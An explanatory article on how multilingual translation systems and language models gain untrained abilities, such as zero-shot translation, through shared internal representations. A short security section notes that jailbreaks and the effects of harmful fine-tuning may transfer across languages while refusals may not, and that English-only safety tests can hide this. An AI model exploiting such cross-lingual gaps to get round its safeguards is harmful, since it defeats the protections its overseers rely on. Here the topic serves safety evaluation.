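# Untrained abilities that arise from shared representations in AI models

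## What does it mean for a model to gain an ability nobody trained?

An untrained ability is something an AI model can do that none of its training examples showed. In the best-known case, a Google translation system that had learned from Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples translated Portuguese directly into Spanish in 2016, although no training example paired those two languages. Image generators can similarly combine concepts they learned separately. In safety work, a developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests in English still doesn't know whether it will refuse the same requests in Zulu.

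### Representations, training and transfer

A language model converts text into numbers and transforms them arithmetically through a series of layers. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterward. The numbers being transformed, called activations, vary with the input, and the pattern they form for a given input is the model's representation of it.

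Languages share parameters when a model uses the same parameters to process all of them. Sharing them reduces the number of models needed. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, pointed out that Google served over 100 languages, so using a separate model for each translation direction would in theory have required about 100² models, or more than 200 even if every translation were to or from English. But shared parameters do not guarantee shared representations. A single network could still give "dog" and "chien" unrelated patterns, in effect acting as two separate models. A representation is shared only if inputs with the same meaning produce a common pattern, whatever their language.

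Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a specific purpose. In preference training, the model produces several answers, people or another model pick the better ones, and training makes similar answers more likely.

Safety training can use either of the later stages. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes the fine-tuning version, in which developers show the model requests that violate their rules, each paired with a refusal. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia (the mixture gives off a toxic gas) but will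 write one for either alone. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would ordinarily refuse. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. If a model answers 2 of 100 harmful requests in English and 30 of the same 100 in another language, its compliance rates are 2% and 30%, and averaging them would hide the difference.

Transfer is the effect of training under one condition on behaviour under another. *Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation for Southern African Languages* (Nyoni and Bassett, 2021) measured it for English-to-isiZulu translation, with only about 30,000 sentence pairs. A model trained on those pairs alone scored 8.7 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's word sequences overlap with a human translator's. Starting from a model that already translated English into isiXhosa, a close relative of isiZulu,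 raised the score to 14.8. Starting from a model that translated English into Shona, a more distant relative, raised it only to 9.6. Transfer can also do harm. When one model learned isiZulu and Shona together, its isiZulu score fell to 6.0.

They also tested the extreme case, zero-shot translation, in which the model has no training examples of the language pair. Their model learned English-to-isiXhosa and isiXhosa-to-isiZulu, then translated directly from English to isiZulu. It scored 10.6, better than the model trained directly on that pair. This is less surprising given that the zero-shot model had about 176,000 sentence pairs to learn from and the other had about 21,000. Papers on language models also use "zero-shot" to describe a prompt that contains no worked examples. A model can be zero-shot in this second sense but not the first if it translates without examples in the prompt after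 training on millions of them.

IsiZulu counts here as a low-resource language, one with little text or few tools for training and testing models. The shortage of testing resources gets less attention. *Nsanku* (2026), an evaluation of translation for 43 Ghanaian languages, reports that only one of them, Twi, had ever appeared in a major multilingual translation benchmark.

### The grid of pairings

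Translating each of 100 languages into the other 99 gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 directions. In *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020) describe a system they built for 100 languages. Most earlier systems had used what they call English-centric training, in which every example has English on one side. With 100 languages, such training covers 99 directions into English and 99 out of it, leaving the other 9,702, or 98%, untrained.

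A system that translates among *n* languages has *n*(*n* − 1) translation directions. Training only on pairs that include English covers 2(*n* − 1) of them, or 2/*n* of the total. This share shrinks as the system adds languages, and at 1,600 languages it is one direction in 800.

Direct training data can fill some of the gap. Fan and colleagues mined the web for translations in thousands of directions, but they assembled test data for only 2,200 of their 9,900 directions. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta system that covers more than 1,600 languages, but its comparison of directions without English included only 514 of the nearly 75,000 possible among the 274 non-English languages in its test set. A model that translates well in one direction may also do poorly in the reverse. *Omnilingual MT* found that existing models can often interpret a low-resource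 language that they cannot write.

The same table works for safety, with languages down the side and kinds of harmful request across the top. With 100 languages and 20 kinds of request, it has 2,000 cells, and safety training in English alone covers 20 of them. Adding ten styles of jailbreak as a third dimension would bring the total to 20,000 cells.

### Untrained, unplanned, unexpected

Descriptions of surprising abilities in AI tend to conflate three properties. An ability is untrained if the data contained no example of the pairing it involves. It is unplanned if the developers neither trained for it nor set out to produce it. It is unexpected if informed people would have predicted that the model would lack it, which depends on who was predicting and when. Any of these properties can hold without the others, and real cases often have only some of them.

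Google's Portuguese-to-Spanish translation was both untrained and unexpected. Johnson and colleagues contrast their result with an "initial expectation that this would not work at all". The ability was hardly unplanned, though, because people in the field already wanted it and were looking for it. By Johnson and colleagues' account, an earlier research team had made zero-shot translation its direct goal, but had achieved it only with additional training on artificial sentence pairs.

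PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google described in 2022, translated surprisingly well although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) used a language tagger to find passages in its training data that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, then matched up sentences that meant the same. They found over 30 million translation pairs, with some for every one of the 44 languages. PaLM's ability to translate between English and Hindi was therefore trained, though nobody had planned it. The search covered only pairs that included English, which make up 88 of the 1,980 translation directions among 45 languages, so it doesn't show whether the data also contained translations between, for example, Hindi and Korean.

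The same model, PaLM, could also translate better than early tests had shown. Researchers normally asked it for a translation by labelling the languages in English, as in "French:". Briakou and colleagues noticed that translations in the training data also came with the language's own name, as in "Français:", and tried that as a prompt. Translation out of English improved by an average of 14 points on chrF, a score like BLEU that compares short strings of characters, and the share of output in the right language rose from 69% to 97%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. Nobody had retrained the model, so the ability had been there since training and earlier measurements had understated it, which is why a low score on a single prompt is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

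### Ruling out growth and memory

If a model handles a pairing that its developers never trained, shared representations are one possible explanation. Another is the model's size, since some abilities are absent in small models and present in larger ones that learned from similar data. Both can be true, because size describes when an ability appears but not how it works. The Anthropic researchers found more overlap between languages inside Claude 3.5 Haiku than inside a smaller model, so greater size may lead to new abilities partly by increasing the sharing.

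The less impressive explanation is that the model memorized the answer, or much of it, from its training data. *Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) examined models trained without any deliberately added translation data and found that they translated a word correctly more often if the training set happened to include bilingual text containing that word.

Removing examples of an ability from the training data and training again is a stricter test of whether the ability was untrained than searching the data for them. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for English paired with French, German and Spanish. Documents in two languages made up about 2% of the web text. Removing them lowered average translation quality from 22.3 BLEU to 9.8, and restoring just those that contained real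 translations, about a seventh of the bilingual documents, raised it to 20.2. Other abilities barely depended on the bilingual documents. Without them, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.5% on one test where the model reads a passage in one language and answers a question in another, but rose slightly on a second such test, and reasoning scores hardly changed. Much of what looked like zero-shot translation was therefore learned from examples nobody had noticed, while understanding across languages mostly was not.

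These models had only 1.35 billion parameters, and the result may not hold at larger sizes. When Briakou and colleagues removed translation pairs from the training data of smaller versions of PaLM, zero-shot translation into English lost 7.4 BLEU points at one billion parameters, but typically only two to three at eight billion.

If a check of the training data finds no examples of the pairing, the model can't have memorised them, but the ability may still not come from a shared representation. Similarity between representations doesn't prove that it does either. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) found that even an untrained network produced more similar patterns for translated sentences than for random ones, possibly because names look alike in both languages. To show that the ability depends on a shared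 representation, researchers need to change the representation and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) and *When Meanings Meet* (2026) both use activation patching for this, which replaces a model's activations at one layer with activations saved from a different prompt. For example, activations saved from a prompt that asks for the English translation of the Spanish word for "mill" can replace those at the same layer when the model runs on a prompt that asks for the French word for "cloud". If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", the saved activations carried the concept without tying it to English. If it writes "mill", they also carried the language.

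The Anthropic team ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, suppressed the internal features that represent "opposite", and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in each language. The team had to raise the new features to six times their normal strength, so the experiment is better evidence that the languages share this machinery than that the machinery accounts for the whole answer. They also didn't check the training data, which almost certainly included English, French and Chinese in combination.

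Leino and Tiedemann come closer to having both kinds of evidence. They trained four models on English and Finnish, with translated text as 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data, and then added a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the output from English into Finnish. An AI judge scored the Finnish as close to perfect, and more translated text in training did not improve it. However, the 0% model may still have seen translations, because the percentages count only those added on purpose. The rest of the training text came from the web, which was also the source of PaLM's unnoticed translations.

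### What this means for security

If English and Zulu requests for a weapon share a representation, training a model to refuse in English may also make it refuse in Zulu. A jailbreak that works in English may also work in Zulu, and damage from harmful fine-tuning may spread the same way. Alternatively, the model's knowledge may carry over to Zulu while its refusals do not. An English-only test gives the same compliance rate in all of these cases. PaLM's prompts raise another problem, because a tester who includes Zulu but asks in only one way may wrongly conclude that the model cannot help.

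Some safeguards already depend on this kind of transfer. Along with their translation system, Alastruey and colleagues built OmniTOX, a toxic language detector that uses a sentence representation shared across more than 1,600 languages, but they trained and tested it on only 30. It does fairly well in those, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A zero-shot version also performed strongly, which is some reason to expect the detector to work in other languages. However, they say that transfer to the other 1,570 or so "remains unvalidated". They also warn that the detector may be tilted toward Western ideas of what counts as toxic, because about 40% of the training examples were in English or Spanish.

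## How did a translation system learn language pairs it had never been shown?

A small change to Google's existing neural translation system made zero-shot translation possible. The system had used a separate model for each language pair. Johnson and colleagues kept its design and changed only the data, adding a marker at the start of each input sentence to indicate the target language. For example, "Hello, how are you?" was preceded by the marker for Spanish and paired with the correct answer, "Hola, ¿cómo estás?". They then trained one model on a mix of examples from several language pairs.

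### One encoder, one decoder, one vocabulary

The model has two main parts. The encoder reads the input sentence and turns it into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. The decoder writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each piece, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors, with the largest weights on the parts of the input that matter most for the next piece. The decoder gets its information about the input sentence from this sum, called the context vector.

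Most earlier multilingual systems gave each language its own encoder or decoder. Google's model used one encoder, one decoder and one vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces for all languages. Even Japanese and Korean shared some word pieces, because text in both languages contains numbers, dates and website names in Latin characters.

The marker named only the target language, so the model had to infer the source language from the words. This can cause mistakes when two languages spell different words the same way, but it also allows input that mixes languages. A model trained to translate Japanese and Korean into English could often handle a sentence that began in Japanese and ended in Korean, although no training sentence mixed the two.

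Sharing also greatly reduced the computing needed. One model with 255 million parameters handled twelve translation directions that would otherwise have needed twelve models with 3 billion parameters in total. Its scores were on average 5.6% lower than those of the separate models, and a version with 650 million parameters reduced the gap to 2.5%.

Suppose the training data covers only Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. The encoder learns to encode Portuguese so that the decoder can write English from it, and the decoder learns to write Spanish from encoded English. If a Portuguese sentence and its English translation have similar enough encodings, putting the Spanish marker in front of the Portuguese sentence should produce a Spanish translation. The training objective doesn't require that similarity, but fitting many languages into the same parameters makes it more likely.

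The training data must still include the source language as a source and the target language as a target. The model in this example can't translate Spanish into Portuguese, because its encoder was never trained on Spanish input and its decoder was never trained to produce Portuguese. It also can't translate a language that was missing from the training data.

### How BLEU scores a translation

To compute BLEU, researchers take the share of the output's words that also occur in the human translation, called the reference, and do the same for runs of two, three and four words. A word or run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". The formula is

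BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word runs that match. BP is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the output.

If the reference is "the ministers approved the new budget on Monday" and the output is "the ministers accepted the new budget on Monday", seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven two-word runs, three of the six three-word runs and two of the five four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/8, and its fourth root is about 0.595. The output therefore scores 59.5, even though most readers would accept it as correct.

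Researchers pool the counts over thousands of sentences, and useful systems often score in the twenties or thirties. BLEU works for comparing systems on the same test set, but it is a poor guide to whether a system is better at Spanish than at Japanese, because languages differ in how they divide meaning into words. An accurate translation into the wrong language scores close to zero, so a low average can come from bad translations or from good ones in the wrong language.

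### Portuguese to Spanish, and harder pairs

Systems without direct training data for a language pair usually pivot, translating into a third language, typically English, and then into the target language. Pivoting takes about twice as long as direct translation, and mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. Johnson and colleagues compared zero-shot translation with pivoting and with direct training.

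| System for Portuguese to Spanish | Direct Portuguese–Spanish data | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | None | 21.62 |
| One model trained on both languages, to and from English | None | 24.75 |
| Two models, pivoting through English | None | 30.91 |
| One model trained only on Portuguese→Spanish | All available | 31.50 |
| The second model above, after a little extra training | About a tenth as much | 31.77 |

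A score of 21.62 was striking because the team had expected complete failure, but it wasn't competitive. Google's older phrase-based technology, which neural translation was replacing, scored 28.99 by translating through English. The more useful finding was that the shared model, with about a tenth of the available Portuguese–Spanish sentences added to its training, did slightly better than the model trained on all of them.

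The gain from 21.62 to 24.75 is odd because the two directions the second model added have Spanish as a source and Portuguese as a target, the reverse of what the task requires. Johnson and colleagues had not expected these directions to help, and they took the gain as a sign that the model was learning a shared representation of all three languages.

Portuguese and Spanish are closely related, but Spanish and Japanese are not. For Spanish to Japanese, the model trained on twelve directions scored 9.14 zero-shot, about half the 18.00 it scored when translating through English. A close relationship between languages doesn't guarantee good zero-shot results either. A model trained on Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian, each paired only with English, scored 56.53 from Belarusian to Russian but 16.73 from Ukrainian to Russian, where a model trained on direct data scored 30.53. Extra training on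 direct data, lasting about 3% of the original training time, raised the first model's Ukrainian-to-Russian score to 29.92.

### Was there an interlingua?

An interlingua is a language-neutral code for meaning, an idea much older than neural networks. Translating among 100 languages through an interlingua would require 100 converters into it and 100 out of it, instead of 9,900 separate translators. Johnson and colleagues suggested that their model had learned a form of interlingua by itself.

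To look for a shared representation of meaning, researchers collected 74 triples of sentences with the same meaning in English, Japanese and Korean. A model trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean translated every sentence into the other two languages, producing 444 translations. Some were between Japanese and Korean, a pair the model had not been trained on. The researchers recorded the context vector at each of the 9,978 translation steps and mapped the vectors with t-SNE, a method that reduces long vectors to two or three dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The points grouped by meaning. One cluster held the translations of a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere, with all three source languages mixed together.

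The map is suggestive, but it covers only 74 triples, and t-SNE shows which points are neighbours more reliably than how far apart the groups are. Shared names and numbers may also explain some of the grouping, as with Leino and Tiedemann's untrained network.

The results were less clear for the second model, which was trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. On a map of 153 triples, many of its zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish formed a large region separate from the translations in trained directions, while others fell among them. Johnson and colleagues then measured how far each zero-shot translation's context vectors lay from those of the same sentence in a trained direction. This distance had a correlation of −0.42 with the BLEU score, so translations nearer to the trained ones tended to be better, but distance accounted for only about 18% of the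 variation in quality. The model seems to have used a shared representation for only some sentences.

Johnson and colleagues also blended two language markers. With mostly Russian and a little Belarusian, the model translated "I wonder what they'll do next!" into Russian. As the Belarusian share approached half, the output passed through Ukrainian before becoming Belarusian. The meaning stayed roughly constant while the language changed, as would be expected if the model represents meaning and language separately. Blends of Japanese and Korean sometimes switched language partway through a sentence. The researchers suggested that the marker loses influence as the sentence goes on and the words already written gain influence.

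### Building the interlingua in

Other researchers tried to build a common code into the design. In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) gave each language its own encoder and decoder but passed every sentence through one shared layer in between. The layer turned each sentence into 50 vectors, regardless of its length. The system needed no language marker, because choosing the Russian decoder was enough to get Russian.

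This design failed almost completely when the training data always paired English with another language, scoring below 1 BLEU between French and Russian. Lu and colleagues traced the failure to the training schedule. Encoded German went only to the English decoder, and encoded English went only to the other decoders. Since no decoder received both, training did not push the two encodings to be alike, even though the same layer produced them.

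To address this, the researchers added a copying task. For part of the training, each language's encoder passed a sentence to the same language's decoder, which had to reproduce it. The German decoder, for example, now had to read encoded German and encoded English in the same way. The score for French to Russian rose to 18.24. In another team's experiments on the same test, Google's design had scored 8.77, pivoting 20.87, and a model trained on direct data 28.29. The new system came within two points of pivoting from Spanish to French, but was more than seven points behind from Chinese to Spanish.

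Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews using the shared layer's output for English reviews, then ran it on German and French ones. It was right 89.2% of the time on the German reviews and 91.1% on the French. This is weak evidence of a language-neutral code, because 86.7% of the German reviews and 88.5% of the French ones were positive, so always answering "positive" would have done almost as well.

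Forcing encodings together can also go wrong, because a common code for translation has to keep different meanings apart as well as bring translations together. In *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019) used encoders and decoders that shared no parameters, and penalised the distance between the encodings of a sentence and its translation. With several ordinary measures of distance, training gave every sentence roughly the same encoding. The encodings then contained no information about the input, so the decoder produced text by continuing from its own previous words. Escolano and colleagues avoided this collapse by rewarding correlation between the two languages' encodings rather than closeness.

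### Output in the wrong language

Google's approach got worse as researchers added languages. In *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 55 million sentence pairs covering 100 languages, always with English on one side. They tested it on the 30 directions among Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Russian. The model averaged 3.97 BLEU, while translating through English with separate models averaged 12.98.

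Only 36% of the system's output was in the requested language. When asked for German, the system sometimes copied the French input word for word. It translated another French sentence as "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal." A deeper network with language-specific parts raised the score only to 5.41, so lack of capacity wasn't the main problem.

*The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) reports the same fault in a model with just three languages. When the model was asked to translate German sentences into French, 60% of its output was French, 25% German and 14% English. Overall, it trailed pivoting by eight to nine BLEU points. On the sentences that came out in the right language, the gap was only 0.5 points in one direction and 2.7 in the other. This suggests that the model could often translate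 the meaning and failed mainly at choosing the language, though those sentences may have been easier for it.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, explain why a model may ignore the marker that names the target language. Zero-shot translation works only if the output language depends on the marker and not on the source language. But when every training pair includes English, every non-English sentence is paired with an English translation, so the marker is redundant for those sentences. The model can learn "Spanish in, English out" as easily as it learns to follow the marker, because both patterns predict the right output in training.

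Gu and colleagues measured this learned link as mutual information, which is defined as

I(i; z) = Σ p(i, z) log [ p(i, z) / (p(i) p(z)) ]

The mutual information between the source language and the output language is zero if knowing the source doesn't help predict the output, and it grows as the prediction improves. Researchers estimated it from the languages of the model's outputs at successive points in training. Zero-shot translation quality fell as mutual information rose. In one run, a model translating Russian into Chinese produced Chinese at first. Later, English words began to appear in the output, and eventually all of it was English.

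The same reasoning may explain the odd gain in Google's experiment. In the model with two directions, Portuguese always became English and English always became Spanish, so the marker was redundant for every training sentence. In the model with four, English could become Spanish or Portuguese, and only the marker determined which. Some of the three-point improvement may have come from the model learning to use the marker. The published scores don't show how much came from this and how much from the common code that Johnson and colleagues proposed.

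Scores on trained language directions did not show whether a system could translate in untrained ones. Gu and colleagues varied technical settings such as how many examples the model processed at once and how they set its initial parameters. Nearly all versions did about equally well on trained directions, but their scores on untrained (zero-shot) directions differed widely, and one version failed on those completely. Zero-shot quality could also decline while the trained directions were still improving, so a developer who chose the version with the best ordinary scores could keep one that had already lost the untrained ability.

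### Repairing the untrained pairs

Arivazhagan and colleagues worked on the encoder. They added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

Loss = CE + λΩ

CE is the ordinary penalty for wrong words in the translation, Ω measures how differently the encoder represents a sentence and its translation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The simpler version condensed each sentence's vectors into one and used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, as Ω. The other version trained a second network to distinguish encoded English from encoded German or French, and trained the encoder to make that network fail. Because every training pair contained English, both versions pulled the encodings of the other languages toward those of English.

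After a few thousand training steps, zero-shot translation was as good as pivoting, and translation in the trained directions had not got worse. Ordinary training had also moved the three languages' context vectors closer together for a while, but then they stopped converging.

Gu and colleagues worked on the decoder instead. For the first 20,000 steps, they replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had to learn to write each language from only the marker and its own previous words before they taught it to translate. They also tried back-translation to create the missing data. A model translates a French sentence from the training set into Spanish, and the result becomes an artificial Spanish-to-French example with the original French sentence as the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues did this during training, picking a random language for each sentence, which kept the computation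 manageable for thousands of directions.

| Test | Zero-shot before | Zero-shot after best remedy | Pivoting through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arivazhagan and colleagues, German to French | 17.0 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| Arivazhagan and colleagues, French to German | 11.8 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| Gu and colleagues, among French, German and Spanish | 29.4 | 33.4 | 31.5 |
| Gu and colleagues, among Arabic, Chinese and Russian | 15.0 | 37.1 | 37.6 |
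| Zhang and colleagues, among six languages | 5.2 | 14.1 | 14.7 |

The best results in the last three rows come from back-translation, which trains the model on artificial examples of the pairs, so they are no longer strictly untrained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the name "zero-shot" by convention. The name better fits the encoder method and Gu and colleagues' decoder training, which by itself reached 32.6 on the French, German and Spanish test. Arivazhagan and colleagues' cosine method reached 31.1 when Gu and colleagues tried it on the same test.

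The success of aligned encodings doesn't prove that the languages lacked a common code before, since changing the decoder can help as much as changing the encoder. Much of the benefit may have come from breaking the link between source and output language. A test on TED talks in five languages supports this, because the ordinary model already translated into the right language and aligning the encodings raised its zero-shot average by only one point, from 16.7 to 17.7.

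Getting the language right isn't always enough. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) describes a method that changes only how a trained model selects its output, favouring candidates in the requested language. On Zhang and colleagues' 100-language data, it cut wrong-language output from 66% to 25% but raised BLEU by only 0.9 points. With 100 languages in one model, many zero-shot translations were apparently poor even in the right language.

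The best evidence in these experiments that a model can translate without an English bridge comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained one on Spanish–English and French–German, two pairs with no language in common. Pivoting was impossible because no chain of training pairs led from Spanish to French. The model still scored 27.5 from Spanish to French and 29.5 in reverse, compared with 42.0 and 40.0 with direct data. Both sets of training text came from European Parliament proceedings, which exist in many languages, so many of the same sentences probably appeared in both sets in different languages. That may have made it easier to align the languages, but the training data never paired a Spanish sentence with a French one.

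### How language models do on pairs without English

These experiments used systems built only for translation, whereas recent research mostly uses general language models. Their pretraining data can include translations that nobody added on purpose, as PaLM's did, so a model may already have been trained on a language pair that doesn't include English.

Early open models also sometimes translated into the wrong language. In *AlignX*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, on translation among Dutch, German, Italian and Romanian. The model answered in the wrong language 31% of the time and averaged 10.9 BLEU. They then trained it further on translations to and from English, with one extra task that made a sentence and its translation more similar in the model's middle layers and another that kept languages distinct at the last layer. Wrong-language output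 fell to 4%, and the average score rose to 21.2 BLEU.

Less than half of that gain came from aligning the representations. Without the alignment task, the same training reached 20.0 BLEU, with 5% of the output in the wrong language. With alignment but without the task that kept languages distinct, 13% of the output was in the wrong language. A model that writes many languages evidently needs to represent them alike at one stage and differently at another. The benefit was smaller with a better starting model. For Llama 3 8B, averaged over all directions among ten languages including English, the full method raised BLEU from 20.3 to 20.8, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 20.9.

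Training a model to translate to and from English doesn't reliably improve its translation between other languages. In *EnAnchored-X2X*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 150,000 translations between English and nine other languages. Translation out of English improved markedly. Among the nine other languages, only translation from Spanish, French and Italian improved much, while translation from Chinese and German got worse.

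They again manufactured the missing data, this time by giving the model each non-English sentence with its English translation and asking for a version in a third language. GPT-4 rated the results at 82.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.6 for pivoting and 78.5 for translating without the English. After training on the best and worst of these translations, all three models they tested improved across 72 translation directions. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, outscored the 12-billion-parameter system that Fan and colleagues had built from 7.5 billion mined sentence pairs.

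Yang and colleagues also point out a flaw in FLORES, a widely used translation test. Its non-English sentences were translated from English, so a system that pivots through English produces English close to the text the human translators worked from, which inflates its score. Pivoting scored close to their direct method on FLORES, but did worse on news text between French and German that didn't have this bias.

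Newer models still do worse on average without English, but scores vary widely between language pairs. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) gives results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on COMET, a score from a neural network trained on human judgments of translation quality. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 0.87 out of English, 0.84 into English and 0.77 over ten pairs without English. Korean to Chinese scored 0.89, above both English averages, while Korean to French scored 0.67. A version that reasons before answering did no better on the ten pairs, and a model with 4 billion parameters was less than 0.02 behind. Small gaps between pairs mean little because their test sentences may differ in difficulty.

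The target language seems to cause more of the difficulty than the source language. When Alastruey and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model, replacing English with another language as the target often lowered translation quality, but replacing it as the source usually made little difference.

The largest recent comparison suggests that English still acts as a hub. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral's Ministral 3 with 12 to 14 billion parameters, in all 1,892 translation directions among 44 languages. They asked whether translation quality between two languages is better predicted by how similarly the model represents those two languages or by how similarly it represents each of them and English.

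To compare target languages, the researchers used a score that doesn't depend on the writing system, log [p(y|x) / p(y)]. Here p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to a translation *y* when the source sentence *x* is in the prompt, and p(y) is its probability without *x*. The score is high when the source sentence makes the translation much more likely. The researchers then looked for the mixture of the three similarities that best predicted this score. Similarity to English got nearly all the weight. The direct similarity between source and target got a weight of zero in the base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and no more than 12% in the versions trained to follow instructions.

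This fits the idea that the models route meaning through something close to English. If so, their shared representation is less neutral than the traditional idea of an interlingua, and more like the English-centred one that Arivazhagan and colleagues deliberately trained for. However, the evidence is only correlational. When the models represent a language much like English, they also tend to represent it much like every other language, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish.

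Closely related languages were an exception. For seven pairs whose speakers can largely understand each other, direct similarity carried at least 84% of the weight. The models may not need English when two languages are this close, though seven pairs is a small sample and shared spelling may have affected the scores. The models compared had at most about 30 billion parameters, so the results may understate what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

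## Why do different languages come to share the same internal representations?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a language model might represent "dog" and "chien" alike, even though nothing in ordinary training requires it. A model has a limited number of parameters, and storing each concept once uses fewer of them. Texts in different languages often state the same facts. And people everywhere write about the same world, so "dog" is related to "cat" and "bark" in much the same way as "chien" is to "chat" and "aboyer".

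### The same facts in two languages

Ordinary training text mixes all these influences. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filipova and colleagues (2025) built a miniature version in which they could vary each influence separately. They trained small models, with about 2 million parameters, on facts about invented people, such as the year or city of a person's birth or death. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages made of random-symbol templates, which shared only names, cities and years. Some births and deaths appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. They tested whether a model that had seen a fact in only one language could complete it in the other.

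Most models almost perfectly completed new phrasings of a fact in its original language. Success in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, rising with the share of events stated in both languages. The researchers varied that share from zero to 30% while keeping the total data constant.

The most puzzling results came from the models with no events in common, which could get up to 99% of birth years right in the other language, but only 55% of death years and about 9% of cities. Blum and colleagues' explanation is that the language of a sentence can be a clue to the answer. If most of the people born in Bern happen to appear in the first language, recognising that language helps the model guess "Bern" before it has learned who was born where. The number of possible answers probably explains much of the difference. With 1,000 people and 20 birth years, about 50 people share each year,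 and they will divide fairly evenly between two languages. With 100 cities, only about ten people share each city, and a split of seven to three is common.

To test this, the researchers added facts about new people, each stated in only one language. In one version, the additions evened out how often each answer occurred in the two languages. In another, the same facts were added in whichever language already had more of that answer. Transfer was consistently worst when the additions increased the imbalance, although the amount of overlapping material was the same. Translation systems failed in a similar way when the source language predicted the output language and they didn't use the marker.

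A clue to a text's language hinders transfer more when it is easy to spot. In the original setup, every template word identified the language. Transfer improved when the researchers fed in the text one character at a time, and got worse again when they put one of the languages in capitals. More varied phrasing also helped, but ten times as many events or ten times as much training did not. This may be why knowledge transfers fairly well between English and Indonesian, which are unrelated but use the same alphabet, and less well between Greek and European languages written in Latin script.

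Models took one course or the other early in training. At first they grouped facts by type, with all the cities together. A model with 8% of events in both languages then began to separate the languages, until Bern in one language was closer to Stuttgart in the same language than to Bern in the other. A model with 30% went the opposite way. Blum and colleagues measured the result with a unification score:

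Unification = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity, X is the model's representations in one language, and Y is its representations in the other. A score near 1 means that changing the language makes little difference. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Picking the run with the best score worked about as well as picking with a small cross-language test, and much better than picking by same-language accuracy.

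The score was much less informative for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Blum and colleagues tested it on facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. When they compared a fact that the model got right in another language with one that it got wrong, the first had the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unification seems to be one of several influences on transfer in a real language model, whereas it almost determines transfer in the miniature.

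### Separate first, or shared from the start?

If lack of room drives sharing, a model should begin by storing languages separately and merge them as space runs short. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) tested this on BLOOM, a family of multilingual models whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved during training). The study trained a simple classifier to identify a text's language from the activations at each layer. At step 1,000, the classifier did well at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy at the first layer had dropped to 57%, and it did worse in the middle of the network than at the end, where the model has to produce words in a particular language.

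For each of 200 concepts, they also found the 500 neurons (single units in the network) that best signalled its presence in each language. Late in training, pairs of languages shared about a sixth of these neurons on average, with the most overlap in the middle layers.

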